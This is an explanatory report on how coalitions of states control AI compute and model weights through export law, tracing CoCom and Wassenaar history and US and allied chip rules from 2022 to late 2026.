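# Export and transfer controls on AI compute and model weights by coalitions of states

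## What do these controls restrict, and who can impose them without a treaty?

Export and transfer controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are legal restrictions on who may obtain the hardware that trains and runs advanced AI systems and, in some cases, on who may obtain or use the systems themselves. The United States has imposed the most extensive controls, in steps since October 2022 and mainly against China. Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of the machines that make advanced chips. No general treaty underlies these controls. Each government acts under its own export law, which requires sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

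Most of the controls restrict compute, the chips and data centres used to develop AI. The usual reason, given in *Beyond Chips* by the American Action Forum, a US think tank, is that China has advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled people, while compute is one of the few remaining inputs that is scarce and that supply-chain controls can reach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods (goods with civil and military uses) that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Belfield explicitly assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. Controls on chips would be less effective if better algorithms, or training spread over many scattered sites, weakened that link.

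### From the chip factory to the hosted model

Using an AI model, such as one that can find security holes in software, requires several things, and a government could in principle control each of them.

The supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment. Five suppliers dominate the market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. The American Action Forum reports that the United States held 41 per cent of this market by value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan held 24 per cent each. A government can block the export of both the machines and the software keys they need to run.

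At the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google for 18 per cent and Amazon for 11 per cent, according to the same review. These figures appear to count capacity by who supplies the chips, not by who owns the data centre, so they measure control over supply more than control over use. The American designers depend on others, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates most of the leading AI chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, added controls on some of this memory.

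Manufacturers build the chips into servers. US rules list both the chips and the servers, since exporters could otherwise avoid a chip ban by shipping the chips inside servers. The chips become harder to track at this stage because more firms assemble and resell servers than design chips, and a lawful buyer can pass a server to an unlawful one.

Once servers are installed in a data centre, people in other countries can use them remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Johor without importing anything. Until recently, US law mostly did not restrict this kind of access, but a rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for some of it.

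Training a model produces its weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can use to run the model. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so few have the weights at first, but copying the file costs almost nothing. In January 2025 the US added the weights of certain advanced models to its control list. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that had created this entry, and it deleted the entry in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

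At the end of the chain, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over a network. What can be controlled at this stage is the user's account, which the developer manages. Governments have begun to restrict this access too. In June 2026, the US administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities.

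A small coalition therefore has the most control over equipment and chips, which are physical, slow to replicate and made by a few firms in friendly countries. It has less control over model weights, and no chokepoint once a developer has posted them for anyone to download.

### How a licence requirement works

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The United States identifies controlled items by a classification number on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Goods that are under US jurisdiction but not on the list are labelled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and most of them are exported without a licence.

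The rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) shows how the other answers matter. (The document writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI throughout, because a presidential order now requires it.) Suppose a US seller has a batch of 3A090 chips.

- If the chips are going to Brazil, the destination triggers the requirement. BIS considers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand unusually likely places for chips to leak onward. A buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States escapes the requirement, provided the seller files reports.
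- If they are going to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, the end user triggers it, because the requirement follows the headquarters of the ultimate parent.
- If they are going to a European-owned data centre in Germany, neither of those applies. The seller still needs a licence if it knows that the centre will supply a large volume of computing power to a Chinese company. Here the trigger is the end use.

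These rules cover China because it is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, counts 22 countries within the new rule's reach, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Under the embargo itself, US policy is to refuse licences for weapons and military services, with narrow exceptions. The chip rules use the same list of countries but set their own terms.

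End-use triggers depend on what the exporter knows, which gives exporters a reason not to ask. To counter this, BIS expects the seller to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a data centre's failure to provide this information as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular items now need a licence, after which the company can't claim ignorance as a defence.

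A licence requirement differs from a ban because officials review each application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless something counts against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under case-by-case review, which applies to the data-centre use just described, they start with neither presumption. The review policy matters to a coalition because two states can list the same chip in the same words while one grants nearly every application and the other almost none.

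### When foreign goods fall under US law

Unlike most national law, US export law applies beyond the country's borders, which is how one state can control a supply chain that it only partly owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in *Part 734*.

A *re-export* is the shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. For example, a distributor in Malaysia needs a US licence to send US-made servers to a buyer in China, even though the servers have already left the United States. If the servers change hands within Malaysia, or their owner puts them to a new use there, the regulations call it an in-country transfer, which can also require a licence.

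A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. An engineer in California who shows controlled design documents to a visiting Chinese colleague has made an export to China. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can occur.

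The *foreign direct product rule* goes further and covers goods that were never in the United States. A foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. A chip fabricated in Taiwan for a European designer can need a US licence because the production line uses American tools. The rule has several versions, each of which pairs a list of products with a set of destinations or users. The version for advanced computing chips applies to any destination, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026. Testing equipment counts as essential, so a manufacturer would have to remove American technology from the whole line to avoid the rule.

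An older rule also extends the EAR to foreign products that contain controlled US parts. It applies when those parts exceed 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some chipmaking equipment bound for China there is no minimum, so a single American integrated circuit can bring the whole machine under the EAR.

An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under US jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a licence. The exporter must still check whether the item, destination, user and use require one. Many foreign-made chips are under US jurisdiction and can still be shipped to most of the world without a licence.

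### From treaty to unilateral rule

States can arrange such controls among themselves in several ways, which differ mainly in how far each state binds itself to the others.

A treaty would be the most binding option. Belfield sketched one that nobody has negotiated, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, states could import the best chips only if their regulation of advanced AI had passed international certification.

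A consensus regime requires less than a treaty. Its members agree on a common list, and each applies it through its own licensing. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main current example, has 42 members, including Russia, and any one of them can block a change.

Under parallel national controls, a few states agree, often privately, that each will restrict the same thing under its own law, without a common institution. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for more of this, calls cooperation "plurilateral" when it covers a narrow set of issues and involves more than two states but fewer than most multilateral bodies have. The usual example is the 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. US law accommodates such partners. For one class of lithography equipment, the Bureau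 of Industry and Security waives its zero-minimum rule if the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list. A footnote dates Japan's listing to 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands' to 9 September 2024.

A political declaration commits governments to a shared aim but does not change any law. For example, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the UK's AI summit in November 2023, does not give customs officers legal grounds to stop a shipment.

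In the most unilateral case, one state imposes its controls on others through the foreign direct product rule. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would threaten allies with this rule. They would have 240 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with the American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would assert jurisdiction over their exports. The Dutch cabinet has objected that this infringes Dutch sovereignty.

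Real arrangements mix these forms. The US–Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, a bilateral trade deal, offers Taiwan better access to the American market and in return obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. Even there, the Taiwanese regulation would bind a Taiwanese exporter, rather than the agreement itself. Every arrangement short of a treaty likewise restrains nobody until a government enacts it in national law. According to Just Security, Chinese firms used the time between the announcement of the 2023 deal and the Dutch amendment of September 2024 to stockpile older lithography machines that still needed no licence, and have since used them to make more advanced chips than the machines could otherwise produce.

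### States, firms and three tests

A coalition of states has enforcement powers that a group of firms lacks, even when the firms hold the chokepoint. ASML can decline an order and Anthropic can close an account without government involvement, but a firm controls only its own sales. It cannot stop a competitor from taking the order, search a warehouse or prosecute a reseller, and competitors that agree to turn a customer away may breach competition law. States, however, rely on firms for most of their information about where chips go.

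Three questions apply to any control, whoever imposes it: can it be enforced, is it lawful, and does it achieve its aim? The answer is often yes to some and no to others.

Enforcement requires that someone can notice a breach and reach the person responsible. According to the American Action Forum, chips still reach restricted countries mainly because enforcers cannot track them at scale. The entry for model weights was on the US control list for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it against anyone.

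An agency needs authority from its legislature to impose controls. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority under the 2018 statute behind the EAR. A rule that is valid under US law may also conflict with another country's law. In April 2026, China adopted regulations that let it forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign jurisdiction it considers improper, which could leave a company such as ASML unable to obey both governments.

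Whether a control works depends on its purpose, and its supporters have different goals. BIS describes its aim as preventing certain foreign actors from using computing power built on US technology to threaten national security. The American Action Forum thinks controls can slow China's progress but not stop it. A control that delayed a Chinese model by two years would achieve what the American Action Forum hopes for but not what BIS describes.

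## What did earlier informal export-control groups achieve?

For most of the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls without a treaty, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members, grew to 17 and closed in 1994.

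### How CoCom worked

In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that CoCom's members had ever put their understanding in writing. They agreed to apply the committee's unanimous decisions in their own national licensing. They also kept its lists and proceedings secret, partly because public debate might have forced some governments to leave. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

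There were three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three grades. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods at all, to sell others only up to a quota, and to sell the rest only if the exporting country monitored their use and reported the sale.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception at the committee's weekly meeting. Any member could veto the request, but vetoes were rare. In 1977, members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also submitted about half of all requests, probably because its firms led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

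These figures leave out sales that governments never submitted to CoCom. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then reversed its decision because the Soviets could get the same presses from France. French firms had exported such presses without asking CoCom, but France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American request.

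In the early years the United States could use aid to put pressure on its allies. It gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but it never did so. It often approved an exception instead, so it didn't have to punish an ally. Later it had to make concessions. *Computers and the Cold War*, a Wilson Center paper, describes how the United States let Britain sell its slower computers to the East to keep Britain engaged in CoCom.

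CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It had no inspectors and no power to penalise anyone, so enforcement depended on each member's customs service, police and courts.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known failure of that enforcement began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy had told Soviet intelligence that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A small Japanese trading firm put the Soviets in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers to control them.

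CoCom's rules prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, and the first machines Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviets had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities a matching account. Both governments approved the exports. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed about 220 tonnes, but no Japanese official noticed that it wasn't the model on the permit. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, which it described as drilling machines.

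The sales took years to come to light. By one account, an employee of the trading firm tried to blackmail his partners and then wrote to CoCom. *The Toshiba Case (1990)*, a personal account in the CIA's in-house journal, instead begins with US intelligence reports in 1986. The United States confronted Japan twice that year. Japan denied the first allegation and rejected the second based on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, but Japan waited until the story had reached the American press.

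Bown (2023) notes in *The Return of Export Controls* that the Japanese courts fined Toshiba only $15,000. The criminal case was so limited partly because a three-year time limit had expired for the machines, so prosecutors could only charge the company over parts and software it had supplied afterwards (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The Japanese government imposed a much heavier penalty, banning Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

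In 1988, the US Congress added its own penalties. It barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling in the United States for three years, and barred them and the wider Toshiba company from US government contracts (Marks 2023, *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*). The same law allowed sanctions against any foreign firm that broke CoCom's rules in future. Bown points out that the harsher the American penalties became, the less willing an ally would be to add a new product to the list.

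The case led to reforms. According to a National Academies study, Japan's trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons before 1987, and the amended law added international security as a reason. In January 1988, CoCom set up a working group on common standards for licensing and enforcement. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) gives April 1991 as the deadline for members to comply, eight months before the Soviet Union broke up.

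The illegal sales went beyond Toshiba and Kongsberg. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg computer controls over ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The rule on machine tools was clear and every member had accepted it, but it failed because licensing officials relied on what exporters told them.

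### Wassenaar and the veto

Two years after CoCom closed, 33 countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It was meant to keep arms and sensitive technology from rogue states and terrorists rather than from a rival bloc. Every six months, its members notify one another of certain sales.

Both CoCom and Wassenaar required unanimity to add an item to a list, but a CoCom member could also veto another member's sale. A Wassenaar member can only veto new controls, which gives the most power to whichever member wants the fewest restrictions.

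Russia's ability to veto changes to the Wassenaar control lists became a serious problem after it invaded Ukraine. Just Security reports that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, including controls on emerging technologies. Members may still control more than the lists require under national law, and by 2024 several were working together to adopt parallel national lists of items that Wassenaar members could not all agree on.

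### Groups that began small

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group also work through national law and have no founding treaty. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it now has 48 members. The Australia Group, which covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, first met in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It began with 15 countries and now has more than 40 members.

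*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes similar controls for AI chips, says that export controls have helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. That is plausible, but it's hard to know how much they contributed, because treaties restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons too, and some provide for inspections. The treaties also give suppliers a reason most of the world accepts for refusing a sale. A coalition on AI would have no such treaty to cite.

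Adding members also makes agreement harder, because both groups decide by consensus and each new member gains a veto. A small coalition to control AI chips could face the same problem if it admitted countries that did not share its aims.

### Two attempts to control software

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning code that evades a device's defences to extract data or run someone else's commands. They were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

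Security researchers objected that the entry described much of their ordinary work. They may write a working attack to prove that a flaw in a program is real, then send it to the program's maker in another country. Under a broad reading of the entry, sending the attack could require a licence. BIS proposed a US version of the rule in May 2015, received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never adopted that version.

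The United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry, and in December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technical knowledge. BIS published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The European Union had applied the 2013 text since the end of 2014, so for years the entry bound European exporters but not American ones.

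The drafting was difficult because spyware companies and defenders can use the same techniques. Their products differ mostly in who will use them and for what, which a technical description doesn't capture.

The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative focused on who uses exported technology. Australia, Denmark, Norway and the United States launched it in December 2021. In a joint statement published by the White House, they promised a voluntary code on software and other technologies used for serious human rights abuses. When the participants endorsed the code in March 2023, the law firm Thompson Hine counted 24 subscribing states.

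The *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, as published by Australia's foreign ministry, asks governments to "make efforts" to ensure that their laws can control exports to likely abusers. Participating governments also agree to share information about risks, meet regularly and discuss human rights concerns about licence applications. The code doesn't mention the Wassenaar Arrangement or the other export-control regimes, so that states outside them can join.

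This made the code easy to sign, but the code has no product list or common licensing policy, so two subscribers could make opposite decisions about the same spyware sale and both claim to be following it. Its main practical value is probably that it puts licensing officials in contact, so they could warn one another about a buyer before anyone approves a sale.

### Did the controls delay the Soviet Union?

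The Soviet Union clearly fell behind in electronics, but it is much less clear that CoCom was the reason. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, found little hard evidence either way. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one, but called export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more blame on Soviet production and management. Marks is more confident and credits export controls with a critical role in winning the Cold War. Marks cites how outdated Russia looked after 1989, but poor production and management would also explain that.

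CoCom may have looked more effective than it was because the Soviets often made poor use of the technology they did obtain. Years after Xerox sold them 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

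The propeller machines seem to offer a clearer test, since they served a known military purpose. One Pentagon official estimated they saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development. If so, the rule had been holding the Soviets back by years until the firms broke it. But estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and according to Merton, a figure of $30 billion rested mainly on the exaggerated claim that the whole nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing. Toshiba said the Soviets already had French equipment for the job. It had an obvious motive to say so, but the Norwegian police findings make the claim more believable.

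On this evidence, CoCom probably made Western technology slower and more expensive to get, but it did not stop a government from buying a few machines that it badly wanted.

AI chips differ from those machines in ways that help a coalition. Firms in at least five countries sold advanced milling machines to the Soviets, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain are each controlled by one to three firms. The Soviets also bought only eight machines from Toshiba and could use them in a single shipyard. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, so smuggling a few hundred does not defeat the control. Model weights are more like the milling machines, because a single copy is enough to defeat it.

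Other conditions are worse for export controls now than they were under CoCom. The Soviet bloc traded little with the West, partly by choice, while US-China trade reached $690.6 billion in 2022. Galeev and Sastry add that China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and that it has recruited specialists from firms such as ASML and TSMC, whereas the Soviet Union had little access to foreign engineers. China is also trying to coordinate its provincial governments so that they don't waste scarce technology by competing for it.

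The fast pace of AI development is another difficulty. CoCom reviewed its lists in full every four years, and Nvidia can release two or more generations of chips in that time.

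## How have states coordinated AI chip controls since 2022?

Since 2022 the United States has usually imposed controls first and then tried to get its allies to adopt similar ones, sometimes by offering their firms easier trade and sometimes by threatening to regulate those firms itself. A timeline of semiconductor controls by SEMI (2026), a chip industry trade association, uses the Wassenaar Arrangement as its baseline and lists six rounds of measures between October 2022 and January 2025. Allies matched parts of some of these rounds.

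### The American rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment that makes advanced chips. It also restricted what Americans could do anywhere in the world, even when no product under US jurisdiction was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). For example, an American engineer could need a licence to service a Dutch machine in a Chinese factory.

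Until Japan and the Netherlands agreed to match the US controls on chipmaking equipment, the three big American equipment makers gave up sales in China while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling there.

BIS's original rules identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. In October 2023, BIS replaced that test with one for performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that without the density test, buyers could have combined many smaller chips into an equally powerful system.

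BIS had also seen Chinese companies get restricted items through third countries, so it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Officials would presume approval for buyers in most of the newly added countries, but denial for those in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

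The equipment half of the revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added tools for making certain chips below the 16-nanometre generation to the American control list. *Higher Fences* describes this as an apparent attempt to catch up with restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted, so the allies were also influencing the American list. BIS also made it easier for Americans to work for companies based in closely allied countries. This helped ASML and Tokyo Electron keep their American staff, but left Dutch and Japanese law to determine more of what those companies could do in Chinese factories.

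### What Japan and the Netherlands matched

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, already needed a licence. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its new rule. This made the rules easier to defend in Beijing, but nobody could tell from the published text how many sales to China officials would refuse.

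The three countries' controls were closest on new, advanced machines and differed more on older ones. The first Dutch rule left out two older immersion models that Chinese factories could still use to make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS claimed jurisdiction over those models when they were going to advanced factories, because they contained American parts. The Netherlands added them to its own list in September 2024, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for these licences. American pressure had brought the controls on these models into line, but too late to prevent the stockpiling.

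Servicing was another gap. Lithography machines need repairs, spare parts and software updates, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that chipmakers also rely on ASML's support to improve the performance of machines they already own. With that support, a factory that can't buy a new machine can still get more out of an old one. The US had restricted Americans' services to advanced Chinese factories from the start, but the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 included nothing as broad.

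The allied controls also left a gap in components. The American rules covered parts going to Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools, while the allied lists mainly covered finished machines. A Chinese toolmaker that could not import a Japanese etching machine might still be able to import pumps and valves to build its own.

These gaps partly reflect different legal methods. The United States restricts machines based on their type and on the purpose of the factory that would use them, and it also restricts what its own citizens do there. Its two partners relied mainly on lists of products, because their laws gave them less power to control how products are used and what people do.

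### Parallel lists in 2024

By the summer of 2024, Spain, France, the United Kingdom and Canada had adopted parallel national export control lists to get around Russia's veto at Wassenaar. The lists covered items including quantum computers and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design manufacturers are adopting for the most advanced chips.

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added similar entries to its control list and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Exporters needed a licence to send the newly listed items almost anywhere, but BIS waived this requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. It judged equivalence item by item, so a country could qualify for quantum computers but not for a particular chipmaking tool, and published the results in a table on its website.

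The exception allows a coalition to form without a treaty. A government joins by changing its own law, and its firms get easier access to American technology in return. Other members cannot veto its entry, but the United States alone decides who qualifies. The exception also depends on whether a country has a control, not on how strictly its officials apply it.

It was probably also an easy case. Few companies were selling quantum computers to China in 2024, so a government could adopt the list without costing its exporters much. Chipmaking equipment was a harder case, since China was one of the industry's largest markets.

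### The exemptions of December 2024

The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, chipmaking tools, and related software and technology.

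The package included two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, described in Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. One covered a short list of advanced tools going anywhere in China. The other covered almost all other listed chipmaking equipment, but only if it was bound for named companies that BIS linked to advanced chip production. Both applied to foreign machines containing even one US-origin integrated circuit, and BIS told exporters to presume that every machine did. In Mondaq's reading, the two versions together affected virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world.

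BIS then exempted equipment shipped from more than 30 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A Dutch firm could therefore keep exporting under Dutch law alone, while a Korean firm selling a similar machine to the same Chinese factory needed permission from the US government.

The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the rules as a push for allied alignment, but the list of exempt countries only partly fits that description. BIS seems to have exempted governments it trusted to regulate their own exporters. It can't have been rewarding all of them for giving up sales, because some make little or no chipmaking equipment. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the two that mattered most, before they had matched the American rules on servicing and components,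 which left the United States with less leverage to make them do so.

### Three tiers and a quota

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, exporters needed a licence or an exception to send advanced chips to any country, and the terms depended on which of three tiers the buyer's country was in.

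- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could import chips for their own companies without a quota.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country had a quota. This group included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. TPP equals the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the rule was written, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

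There were several ways around the quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards it. A government could double its quota by reaching an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in middle-tier countries, if they kept no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one such country.

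The rule was meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and to give everyone else a reason to accept American security conditions. It would also have limited how many chips could leak to China through any one country. But it divided countries that Washington otherwise treated as allies. It put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, although goods move freely among all of them, and the European Commission objected.

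The quotas never applied to any shipment, so there is no evidence on whether they would have reduced smuggling or persuaded governments to tighten their own controls. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have hurt American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

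According to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), a side effect of the decision was to create an opening for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, without a licence. The 2023 rules had covered such subsidiaries. The opening apparently arose because the Diffusion Rule had replaced the older requirements with a worldwide one, and once BIS stopped enforcing it, companies could dispute which requirements still applied. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had very likely bought the chips "at scale". BIS issued guidance to close the opening around the end of May 2026, but did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

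BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes this as a return to narrower controls. The rescission removed the tiers, their special exceptions and the rule's entry for model weights. It also narrowed the worldwide licence requirement to roughly the countries on the 2023 list, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

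### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version of the MATCH Act, which aims to close gaps in the equipment controls by pressing allies harder. Zhang reports that the bill would give allies up to 240 days to align, with 150 days of diplomacy and a possible extension of up to 90. If that failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to act.

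The bill would cover more kinds of immersion lithography machine than the Dutch list does. The Senate version would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing such licences. That would undo much of the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in 2024.

The Dutch government has openly fought the bill, calling its reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Its chief financial officer has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing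 machines. ASML has an interest in making that argument, but the risk is real, since Chinese toolmakers gain customers when foreign ones have to leave.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision, so ASML and other suppliers would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban.

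Two other bills were due to go into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though Washington has been allowing some sales of the older H200. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips. Both would mainly tighten American controls, whereas the MATCH Act is aimed directly at allied governments.

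### Pax Silica

The State Department has taken a gentler approach through Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains that it launched on 12 December 2025 at a summit in Washington with eight other countries. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's Ukrainian report *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*, seven states signed the founding declaration that day: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UAE and the Netherlands attended without signing. VOA (2026) omits the United Kingdom from its list of founding signatories.

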